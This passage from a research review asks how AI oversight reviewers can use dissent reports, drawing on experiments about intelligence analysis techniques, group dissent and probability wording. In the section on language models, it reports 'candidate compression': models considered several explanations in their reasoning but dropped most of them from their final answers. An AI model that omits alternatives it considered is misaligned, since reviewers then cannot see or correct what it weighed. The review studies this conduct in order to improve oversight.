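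Both papers argue that ACH is unlikely to do better on real problems, where the evidence is incomplete and sometimes deceptive. That is plausible for combining evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the method helps people find new hypotheses.

### Correcting and pooling the answers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the analysts' probabilities after collecting them. They first adjusted each analyst's four answers by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each falls by five points. Across all 50 analysts, the adjustment cut the mean absolute error from 0.23 to 0.15, or 35%. It helped the ACH group more, because their totals were further from 100%, and left the two groups about equally accurate.

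The researchers then averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original figure. Most of this gain came from the first few analysts. Adding a second analyst and then a third each brought a significant improvement, but no further addition did. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not help.

Someone who ignored the evidence and wrote 25% for every tribe would have an error of 0.135. Individual analysts' adjusted answers were slightly worse, at 0.15, so the 35% improvement came mostly from removing exaggeration. The pooled answer, at 0.09, was clearly better. The researchers also found that the analysts' averages ranked the tribes better as more people were included, which also suggests that pooling recovered real information. Averaging random numbers reduced the error too, because it pulls every answer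 towards the middle, but it did not improve the ranking.

Real forecasts provide some evidence too. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner of a classified prediction market where US analysts made forecasts and could see the combined estimate. These forecasts were substantially more accurate than those the agencies had produced conventionally on the same questions. Earlier, Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence forecasts were too cautious and that moving the stated probabilities closer to 0% or 100% removed much of this bias.

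In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose that agencies add forecasting methods while keeping structured techniques. This seems reasonable because a team can list its hypotheses in a matrix and still collect separate probabilities from its members.

### Trials with other people and other tasks

Earlier experiments on ACH were smaller and produced mixed results. Lehner and colleagues (2008, reviewed by Dhami and colleagues) gave 24 people evidence that first favoured one hypothesis and later supported another. ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people with no experience of analysis, partly because the experienced group showed less bias to begin with. ACH did not make either group more willing to switch hypotheses. Some people in the comparison group already knew ACH and may have used it.

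Convertino and colleagues (2008) studied nine three-person groups of students who used a collaborative version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Confirmation bias appeared in every group but was stronger where the members started with similar beliefs. This suggests that real differences of opinion reduced bias that ACH alone did not remove, although nine groups are too few to establish this.

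More favourable evidence comes from a study that the Joint Military Intelligence College published in 2000. According to Artner and colleagues, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved the accuracy of military analysts in one controlled experiment and had little effect in another. However, Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. They also cite an experiment in which a graphical display of evidence led naval personnel to pay less attention to confirming evidence. The way evidence is displayed may therefore matter as much as the analytic procedure.

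Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested ACH in a trial with 159 psychologists and psychology students, who assessed the credibility of a child's statement in an abuse case. Each participant acted as an expert witness for the defence, for the lawyers representing the alleged victim or for the court. Those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the statement more than those working for the alleged victim did. ACH did not significantly reduce this difference, and it did not change the credibility ratings.

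The comparison group in this trial followed the standard that German courts already set for such experts, which requires them to consider alternative hypotheses and try to reject them. The trial therefore tested whether a formal matrix adds anything to a looser search for alternatives. Otzipka and Volbert had planned for 206 participants but could not find enough people with the necessary knowledge, so they could easily have missed a small benefit.

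Otzipka and Volbert summarise two earlier sets of experiments on credibility assessment that come closer to what a dissent report does. Sauerland and colleagues gave mock experts three alternative scenarios for a case and found that this did not make them less partisan. Arbiyah and colleagues presented an alternative scenario before participants read the file, in case timing explained that result. Neither of their two experiments showed an effect on its own, but the combined data showed a very small effect on how guilty participants thought the suspect was. Giving people another account of the facts, without new evidence for it, seems to change few minds.

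General training about bias has had better results. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a 40-minute session on 71 analysts who prepare one European country's official national risk assessment, and on 118 students. The session explained common biases and included a group exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Both groups scored lower on a questionnaire measuring confirmation bias after the session.

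But everyone in this study received the training, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar questionnaire twice. The researchers also did not test whether the analysts' risk estimates became more accurate. Someone can learn to search for evidence with less bias and still combine it badly, as the British analysts did.

### Why some reviews are favourable

Artner and colleagues read 63 reports from US intelligence agencies, of which 18 showed signs of a structured technique. In these 18, analysts generally considered a broader range of outcomes. In the others, analysts mostly assumed that current trends would continue, and often did not state or question the assumptions behind that forecast. The reviewers thought the techniques led to more sophisticated analysis and prepared policymakers better for surprises.

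In their review, Artner and colleagues did not check which reports proved correct. They also could not separate a technique's effects from the reasons for using it, since report writers may use alternative scenarios when a question is already broad and uncertain. They present the work as a pilot and draw no firm conclusions about the techniques' value.

In a 2017 review of 12 techniques, Stephen Coulthart judged analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) effective and its evidence base highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reject this verdict because the studies were small, several lacked a proper comparison group, and almost none measured accuracy. They also point out that Lehner and colleagues found no benefit for experienced analysts.

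Much of the disagreement is about what the techniques are for. Artner and colleagues compare intelligence analysts to football scouts, who help a coach prepare for an opponent rather than predict the score. By that standard, a report that describes three possible futures succeeds if it prepares the reader for all three. Critics want to know whether the analyst gave each future the right probability.

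The same dispute arises over scenario exercises. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found in two experiments that developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson replied that agencies use scenarios to outline possible futures rather than predict which one will happen.

The critics' standard is usually more relevant to AI oversight. A reviewer who has to accept or reject an AI system's answer needs to decide correctly, and considering more possibilities is useful only if it helps with that. A reviewer who is planning for several outcomes, or suspects that every model has missed something, has more reason to value breadth.

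One of the 63 reports set out two opposing forecasts of a country's politics, each argued by a separate team. Artner and colleagues complain that the report did not indicate whether the analysts really disagreed or were only doing an exercise, or how many of them favoured each side. Readers need to know this because only real disagreement is a sign that the question is hard.

### Language models that use the techniques

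Developers can also give structured techniques to the AI system itself, hoping it will produce better alternatives for people to consider. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 language models on 988 cases, built from scientific papers, accident reports and other expert documents with the conclusions removed. Each model had to propose hypotheses worth investigating, once directly and once with a library of 12 structured techniques to choose from, including ACH. Another language model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into ratings.

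The techniques had almost no effect on average. Nine models improved and six got worse. Kimi K2.5 gained the most, 88 rating points, and won 21% of its comparisons with the techniques, up from 12% without them. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the most, nearly 60 points, and its share of wins fell from 72% to 57%. A model's initial strength did not predict whether it would benefit.

The effect varied with the type of case. With the techniques, 12 of the 15 models did better on accident investigations, but 13 did worse on biomedical research. The techniques generate alternative hypotheses, which may have helped on the accident cases because the models could report several. The biomedical cases asked for a single main hypothesis, so the alternatives may have made it harder to choose. The biomedical result is less certain, however, because the judging model agreed least with human experts in that field.

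Zhong and colleagues also read some of the models' reasoning and found a failure they call candidate compression. A model would identify several plausible explanations and then leave most of them out of its final answer, so someone who saw only the answer would not know the model had considered them. A developer could prevent this by building the dissent report from the alternatives in the reasoning instead of asking the model for a summary. But the ratings measured how well grounded and useful the hypotheses looked, not whether they were true, so it is unclear how many of the omitted explanations were worth a reviewer's time.

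### A prediction for AI oversight

If reviewers of AI output behave like the British analysts, a matrix of rival answers will make them better at finding and ranking the relevant evidence but no better at deciding whether the AI is right. They would override the AI when it was wrong and follow it when it was right about as often as before, even though their notes looked more thorough. Researchers who graded the notes, or asked reviewers whether the matrix had helped, could wrongly conclude that it had improved their decisions.

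Pooling reviewers' judgments is more likely to improve the decision itself. Two or three reviewers would each estimate the probability that the AI's answer is right, without seeing one another's figures, and the team would act on the average. This takes two or three times as much labour, so it makes most sense where an error would be serious. Averaging several AI models takes less labour but should help less, since leading models make many of the same mistakes.

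An average also hides the disagreement that a dissent report is meant to reveal. Two reviewers who both say 50% have the same average as two who say 10% and 90%, but the second pair probably know or believe different things. A team could record the separate judgements first, act on the average in routine cases, and ask the reviewers to explain their figures when they are far apart.

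## Experiments on dissent in human groups

Reviewers whose estimates differ widely have a real disagreement to discuss, but groups often agree too early. Management researchers have therefore developed procedures that create disagreement on purpose. Experiments on these procedures, and on groups whose members actually disagree, give some idea of how people respond to dissent.

### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

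In devil's advocacy, one person is assigned to attack a plan. If a company's managers want to build a second factory, for example, the critic might question the sales forecast, and the managers then keep, change or drop the plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also presents a rival plan based on different assumptions, such as hiring another manufacturer because sales may soon fall. The managers debate both plans and decide which assumptions they believe. The management researcher Cosier identifies the requirement for a definite alternative as the basic difference between the two methods. A dissent report that contains only objections resembles devil's advocacy. Including a rival answer makes it closer to dialectical inquiry.

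Researchers often compared both procedures with the "expert approach". *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984) describes this approach as basing decisions on analyses and proposals by staff experts. A reviewer who sees only an AI system's answer is in much the same position as a decision maker using this approach.

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research found both procedures better for groups than the expert approach.

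The evidence is less clear on which procedure is better. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) counted 52 studies since the first in 1969. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Many of the experiments used one type of laboratory task, in which people learn to predict an outcome from several imperfect clues. *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy* (Schweiger and Finger, 1984) found signs that the order of presentation may have affected such results.

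*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation on intelligence techniques, also found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy. But it rated the evidence for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses the same way, and that technique did not make the 50 British analysts more accurate.

### Whether the critic has to mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an objection works equally well when the critic is only playing a part. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) gives Nemeth's account of a first experiment, begun in 1998. Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, and all initially favoured less than $150,000.

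Each participant believed that the messages on the screen came from the other three people, but the experimenters had written them in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

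Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of their original position, which psychologists call bolstering. Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate can make people more convinced that they were right. However, this comparison with sincere dissent does not establish that a devil's advocate is worse than no critic.

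The second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one advocate agreed with the assigned argument and another disagreed, but did not know the third's opinion. In every condition, an accomplice typed the same script during eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. Only sincere dissent led participants to suggest more solutions and more creative ones. It did better even than the devil's advocate known to agree with the argument.

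Business Standard's *Book Extract* suggests that devil's advocates often fail because they have little to gain from arguing hard. That may be true in meetings, but it can't explain these results, because the words were the same. Nemeth, interviewed by Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, attributes the effect to the dissenter's belief rather than the information. She says people rethink an issue when they meet someone who really sees it differently, and cannot argue properly with someone who is pretending.

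Neither experiment had a correct answer, so neither shows that sincere dissent makes decisions more accurate.

### Groups that could find a right answer

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers on how groups look for evidence. In each three-person group, either everyone favoured the same option or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement was more effective than devil's advocacy at preventing groups from seeking mainly evidence for the option they already favoured.

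A later experiment tested whether disagreement also leads to better choices. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. In most groups, the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw three good and three bad points for C, but four good and two bad for each of the others. Psychologists call this a hidden profile because members can identify the best option only by combining what they know.

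All 19 groups whose members received every fact chose C. The other 116 groups did much worse, and their success depended on what the members preferred before the discussion.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups | Facts about C mentioned | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 46% | 7% |
| Disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 46 | 58% | 26% |
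| Disagreed, and one member preferred C | 42 | 77% | 62% |

Disagreement therefore helped even when everyone was wrong, which supports the claim in *Minority Influence Theory* (Nemeth, 2010) that dissenters stimulate better thinking even when they are mistaken. Expressed as correlations, the effect of disagreement alone was about 0.24, and the further effect of having a member who preferred C was 0.36. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed.

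But a group choosing at random among four candidates would pick C 25% of the time. Disagreement among people who were all wrong stopped a misleading consensus from swaying the group, but the group still did no better than chance. Groups improved much more when someone already supported the right answer. For a panel of AI models, it therefore matters how often the minority answer is correct, and in the test on Colombian law it often was.

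The researchers formed groups based on members' existing preferences, so they could not assign people to conditions entirely at random. The task also led nearly everyone to a wrong first choice, so the experiment could show the benefit of challenging a wrong majority but not the harm of challenging a right one. In terms of AI review, it measured something like corrective overrides but not needless rejections.

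Other hidden-profile experiments have had less clear results. In the original, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, groups set up to disagree found the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups set up to agree. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues, half of the groups whose members all disagreed found the best option, but each group had three members who favoured different options out of three, so one member always favoured the best one.

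In *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, Klocke (2007) gave 30 groups of three a modified version of the pilot task. Some groups first had training about one of two common failings, either neglecting facts that only one member knows or clinging to a first preference. Among the ten groups without this training, those that disagreed made better decisions. Disagreement accounted for an estimated 38% of the variation in decision quality that remained after statistical adjustments. This is a large effect, but the evidence for it was weak because there were so few groups (one-tailed *p* < 0.10). Across all 30 groups, the figure was only 4% and not statistically significant.

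The training led groups to discuss more facts but did not improve their decisions. Decision quality was associated with how fairly members judged the facts, not with how many they mentioned.

Assigned dissent can also help with hidden profiles. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, though with more personal friction. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the profile is harder to uncover. The benefit is compatible with Nemeth's result, because a devil's advocate can be less useful than a sincere dissenter and still be better than no dissenter. The friction matters because, as De Dreu and Weingart note, the benefits of disagreement quickly disappear when conflict becomes intense. A written objection from software should at least cause less ill feeling between colleagues.

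The two kinds of dissent may also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had three-person groups divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. The aim was to reduce escalation of commitment, the tendency to continue or increase investment in a losing course of action. Escalation fell in groups that both disagreed beforehand and used a devil's advocate, perhaps because the procedure gave members who already had doubts a chance to press them. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than the pilot experiment, because spending less on a losing option is not always the better decision.

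### What might survive in a written report

Dissent could improve decisions by supplying new information, by changing how people search for evidence, or by lowering their confidence in their first view. These effects are easy to confuse in a live discussion, but some should work better than others when a reviewer working alone reads an objection and cannot question whoever made it.

Dissent's effect on information search may weaken the most when a reviewer reads a dissent report alone. In the hidden-profile conditions of the pilot experiment, every group had the same total set of facts, so disagreement helped only by making members share more of what they knew. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that this livelier discussion largely explained why groups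 that disagreed said more about the best candidate, C, and so chose C more often. A reviewer reading alone has no such discussion, and the researchers warn that reading a different opinion may not have the same effects as discussing it.

Two studies cited by Klocke suggest that showing opinions without reasons can do harm. In one, just learning the other group members' preferences made people's decisions on a hidden-profile task worse. In the other, people told that a fictitious partner disagreed with them passed on more one-sided information than people told that the partner agreed. A dissent report that shows only a two-to-one vote could have similar effects, so it may be better to present the evidence before the vote.

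Nemeth's experiments are more encouraging, because scripted text on a screen was enough to change how people thought, even though it could not properly answer their questions. But the participants thought a real person at the same table held the opposing view. It is uncertain whether readers would also treat a language model's answer as a sincere opinion.

Reviewers can also look for objections themselves. Nemeth praises an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff choose a stock and then spend several days writing about why the choice is wrong. This is an anecdote, not a trial, but it shows a practice in which the people making the decision have to work out the objections. If an AI system writes those arguments for them, they may skip that work.

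Dissent's effect on confidence should carry over more easily to writing, because a reader can become less sure without talking to anyone. Lower confidence was an important part of the explanation for the results with employees and managers. But it helps someone reviewing AI output only if confidence falls more when the AI is wrong, and objections written on instruction may lower it just as much when the AI is right.

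The benefit of new information should carry over best from human dissent to AI dissent. If an objection to an insurance decision quotes an exclusion clause, the clerk can check the clause in the policy, no matter who wrote the objection or why. The clerk may still give the clause too little weight. In a study by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt that Klocke describes, people often kept their wrong first choice after seeing all the facts needed to correct it, because they judged facts that supported their choice to be more credible. Objections may therefore work better if reviewers see them before they settle on the AI's answer.

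The experiments suggest that an objection from an AI system told to play devil's advocate will help reviewers less than a real disagreement between systems, unless the objection contains facts that reviewers can check. A vague assigned objection might even make reviewers less likely to override the AI when it is wrong, if they respond by thinking of reasons why the AI is right.

An experiment could separate two possible reasons for such a difference. Researchers could show reviewers identical objections to the same mix of right and wrong answers, described either as another model's own conclusions or as criticism written on request. Any difference in the reviewers' decisions would come from how people respond to apparent sincerity. A second comparison could label every objection the same way but vary whether objections appear on every answer or only where models really disagree. That would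 measure how much reviewers gain from the link between disagreement and error.

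## Experiments on probability words and numbers

Besides objections and rival answers, a dissent report can state how sure the system is, using a word such as "likely" or a number such as 70%. A reviewer who misreads that word or number will misjudge how carefully to check the system's output. Intelligence agencies have argued since the 1950s about whether words or numbers convey uncertainty better, and researchers have tested both on national security officials and the public.

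### From "serious possibility" to a standard scale

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked what odds the phrase meant. Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the same question of the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

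The board had worked over the text and agreed on it without noticing that its members disagreed about the probability. This was the 29th estimate in the series, and Kent wondered how many earlier ones had hidden similar differences. A vague word in a dissent report could also hide the disagreement that the reader needs to see.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first tried to assign odds to 11 phrases but decided the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. Their second chart had five steps, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" objected that such definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also argued, and Kent admitted, that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent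 eventually gave up trying to establish an agreed vocabulary.

People agreed more closely on the meaning of everyday terms than on that of "serious possibility". In an early survey published by the CIA, analysts and policy staff both most often put "unlikely" at 20%, and about 80% of each group gave a figure close to that.

Intelligence agencies now have official scales for probability words. The US standard, *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203; Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), requires analysts to use seven terms or a matching set of synonyms. NATO has a five-term scale.

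| Term | US range | NATO range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | no such term |
| Very (or highly) unlikely | 5–20% | below 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 60–90% |
| Very (or highly) likely | 80–95% | above 90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | no such term |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the US scale, set out in ICD 203, but "unlikely" on NATO's, so a reader who has memorised one scale can misread a report that follows the other. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief estimates that only a tiny percentage of thousands of US assessments used the ICD 203 framework.

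US analysts also have to explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgement, which is different from how probable the judgement is. Someone about to toss a fair coin can give heads a 50% chance with high confidence. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a foreign leader's plans might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because one new report could change the estimate completely. Under ICD 203, an analyst may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

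This rule has not ended the confusion. In a 2019 paper, the US government's National Intelligence University (NIU) found that agencies used different criteria for "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence, and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The paper also notes that probability and confidence are not fully independent. It makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain and then express low confidence in that judgement, since weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty.

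A dissent report could confuse an insurance clerk in the same way. The clerk might read "covered, 70% confidence" as a 70% chance that the policy covers the claim, or as a rating of the evidence. The report would be clearer if it gave the probability in one sentence and explained in another that one of three models disagreed because of an exclusion clause.

### Where the reader sees the number

An official scale helps only if readers use it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, had 924 members of the public read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant. One group saw only the words. The other groups could click a link to the ICD 203 table, hover over the word to see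 its range, or read the range in brackets beside it.

*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared forecasts given in words, in numbers and in both, using 1,202 participants in Canada and the United States. Participants first saw NATO's scale, then read an analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. For example, the analyst might describe the survival of half of them as "likely", as "likely (namely, there is a 60% - 90% chance)" or as having a 60–90% chance. Participants then gave a lowest, best and highest estimate.

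| What readers saw | Best estimate within the official range | Overlap between the reader's range and the official one |
|---|---|---|
| **Wintle and colleagues** | | |
| Word only | 59% | 32% |
| Word, with a link to the table | 64% | 39% |
| Word, with the range on hovering | 65% | 40% |
| Word, with the range in brackets | 82% | 66% |
| **Mandel and Irwin** | | |
| Word only | 40% | 40% |
| Word and range | 69% | 72% |
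| Range only | 69% | 75% |

The two experiments calculate overlap differently, so their figures are not comparable. Suppose a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, so the ranges share 10 points. Wintle and colleagues divide this by the 19 points the two ranges span together, which gives 53%. Mandel and Irwin divide it by the 14 points in the reader's own range, which gives 71%.

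Within each experiment, readers came much closer to the official meaning when the numerical range was next to the word or replaced it. Links and hover text helped little, partly because fewer than half of the participants used them. Those who opened the table did so for an average of two of the eight sentences. In an earlier experiment with climate reports, which Wintle and colleagues cite, participants opened the guide only one time in eight. If a developer defines "likely" on a help page, most reviewers will probably never read the definition.

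Among Mandel and Irwin's word-only participants, those who had just seen NATO's terms with their numerical ranges gave best estimates about as far from the official meaning as those who had seen the terms alone. The median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, meaning many readers barely distinguished the two words. More than a third of word-only participants answered within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw both formats and 6% of those who saw only numbers.

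People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. The forecast may also have encouraged this answer, because it concerned the fate of half the civilians. But participants in an experiment about a company's shares, also recruited through a paid online panel, took "unlikely" to mean 48% on average, so the mention of half can't be the whole explanation. Wintle and colleagues' volunteers, who had signed up to hear about a research project, put it at 22% when they saw the word by itself. The size of the problem evidently depends a good deal on who is reading and how carefully.

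The design of these experiments also favours numbers, because a participant who reads "60–90%" can copy the answer from the screen when asked what probability the analyst meant. Even so, 31% of the people who saw only the range gave a best estimate outside it. In both experiments, people with better numerical skills agreed more closely with the official scale.

Adding the word to the range brought no benefit in Mandel and Irwin's experiment. They also cite a 2016 study in which people given information about a cancer treatment overestimated the risks much more when a word such as "common" accompanied the number. The range in "likely (55–80%)" defines the word, but a reader may take it to describe the analyst's uncertainty about this particular event. A single figure, as in "likely (about 70%)", avoids that mistake.

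### Combining several probabilities

A reviewer may have to combine estimates from several models, or from several steps of one plan. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, with 213, 201, 26 and 343 participants, in which people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Their answers were more accurate and more coherent with numbers than with words. According to Mandel and Irwin, participants with better numerical skills did better with the numbers but not with the words. Participants also translated the same word into different numbers within a short session.

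The vagueness of a probability word matters more when several steps must all succeed. Suppose an AI system proposes a four-step repair and calls each step "likely" to succeed. If the steps are independent, the whole repair has a 41% chance of working when each step has an 80% chance, but only a 9% chance when each has a 55% chance. The US scale uses "likely" for both 55% and 80%, and someone who reads the word four times may conclude that the repair will probably work.

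People may also combine experts' verbal forecasts differently from numerical ones. In a study described in Dinerstein's *How to Combine Experts' Predictions?*, one of the two formats moved people towards a more extreme estimate. Greater certainty is reasonable when the experts have independent evidence, but much less so when the forecasts come from AI models that share errors.

### Words that sound like advice

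Two phrases can express the same probability and still lead people to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of being effective as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical value. The phrases draw attention to the treatment working and failing, respectively.

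Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, studied how the choice between words and numbers affects trust in the forecaster. In experiments with 258 and 601 people, participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser said that a substantial rise was "unlikely" or "likely", or put the chance at about 20% or 70% (25% or 75% in the second experiment). Participants were told that they had followed the forecast and whether the shares had risen or fallen. They then rated how accurate the forecast was, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

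When shares rose after a low-probability forecast, participants found an adviser who had said "unlikely" less credible than one who had given a number. When the shares fell, they found the adviser who had said "unlikely" more credible. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. Collins and Mandel argue that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets the credit or blame for the outcome. A 20% chance of a large profit is more ambiguous, and some investors might take it as encouragement.

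In the second experiment, participants thought words conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and numbers did the reverse. Whether a clear recommendation had worked out predicted a forecaster's credibility much better than the forecast's numerical error did. This is a poor way to judge a forecaster, because an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so a single occurrence is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good.

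In AI oversight, telling a reviewer that "an error is unlikely" may work as an instruction to approve the answer, while "there is a 20% chance of an error" leaves the reviewer freer to consider how much harm the error would do. Collins and Mandel recommend separating the forecast from the advice, giving the forecast in numbers and the advice as a reasoned argument.

### Whether numbers create false rigour

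Critics' main objection to numbers in intelligence work is that they create an "illusion of rigour" by making a guess look scientific. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in two of its major product lines in 1976, according to the CIA, and later abandoned the trial. By 2015 its guidance to analysts was not to use percentages for likelihood. If the critics are right, officials who see numbers would be too willing to act and too reluctant to wait for more information.

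Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), tested this with 407 national security officials, most of them senior military officers, and about 3,000 members of the public. In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or aid mission, with probabilities given either in words or as percentages. They rated their support for the action, and for waiting, on seven-point scales.

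| Group | Change in support for acting when probabilities were numerical |
|---|---|
| 208 officials, three scenarios | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 199 other officials, hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public, three scenarios | −0.45 |

Numerical probabilities did not increase support for action in any group, and they had little effect on it in the main sample of officials. They also made people more willing to wait. Among the 199 officials who considered only the hostage rescue, average support for delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The experiment therefore does not support the fear that numbers encourage reckless decisions.

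Part of the extra caution may have come from how the researchers translated words into numbers. In the hostage scenario, "unlikely" harm to civilians became a 35% chance, but in a review of earlier studies that Friedman and colleagues cite, the usual meaning of "unlikely" was 16%. "Likely" became 65%, against a usual 69%, and "very likely" became 80%, against 85%. Participants in the word group could see the scale of terms, but if they interpreted the words in the usual way, the numerical version gave its readers good reason to be more cautious, because it described a riskier mission with less chance of success.

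More caution is not always better, either. These scenarios had no correct answer, and sometimes the right decision is to act on incomplete information.

### The cost to people who make estimates

Friedman and colleagues' second experiment tested whether numbers help or hurt the people who make estimates. The 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half could use any percentage and half chose from seven probability terms. To compare the two formats fairly, the researchers grouped the percentages into the same seven steps before scoring.

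They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. Someone who gives a false statement a 95% chance scores 0.90, while someone who gives it 80% scores 0.64. If the statement is true, the scores are 0.0025 and 0.04. Moving from 80% to 95% therefore improves the score slightly if the statement is true, but worsens it much more if it is false.

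Officials who used numbers scored 14% worse than those who used words. Among members of the public, the difference was 11%. Those who used numbers were overconfident, and their more extreme estimates accounted for the gap in accuracy. Officials' numerical estimates were 26 percentage points from 50% on average, compared with 19 for verbal ones. A person who starts at 100% and subtracts a little for doubt may stop at 95%, whereas "very likely" also covers lower probabilities.

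The gap came mainly from poor estimators. Without the worst quarter of participants, the gap among officials shrank to 5%, and in the better half it was not significant. The gap also depends on how the words are interpreted. When the researchers scored the terms by their usual meanings instead, the gap among officials was only 6%.

This matters for oversight when reviewers give their own probabilities, for example so that a team can average several independent judgements. They may need practice first. Friedman and colleagues cite research from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study, in which a one-hour training session markedly reduced overconfidence.

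### Precise forecasts still have to be accurate

A clear number is useful only if it comes from a good estimate. In the survey, 98% of the officials did better than random guessing, but that is an easy test. Picking a random probability for each question gives an expected Brier score of about 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

The real forecasts that Mandel and Barnes examined were too cautious rather than overconfident, so working analysts may do better, or at least make a different mistake. Friedman and colleagues take this as a sign that their experiment exaggerates the danger for professionals, who have more training and stronger reasons to be careful. That seems likely, but one set of forecasts cannot establish it for every agency or topic.

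Numbers make such errors easier to find and correct. If events that an agency calls 70% likely turn out to happen 85% of the time, a reader can adjust the next forecast. The reader can't do that with "likely" unless everyone agrees on what it means. Between 2004 and 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit showed that adding numbers is practical. Its analysts put figures from 0/10 to 10/10 beside their probability words, and Barnes reported that staff resisted at first but got used to it.

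### What language models mean by "likely"

When an AI system writes the report, the reviewer also has to know whether it uses probability words as people do. In 2024, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* found that GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 of 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. The models were closest to people on expressions of near-certainty, and differed more when the researchers prompted them in Chinese.

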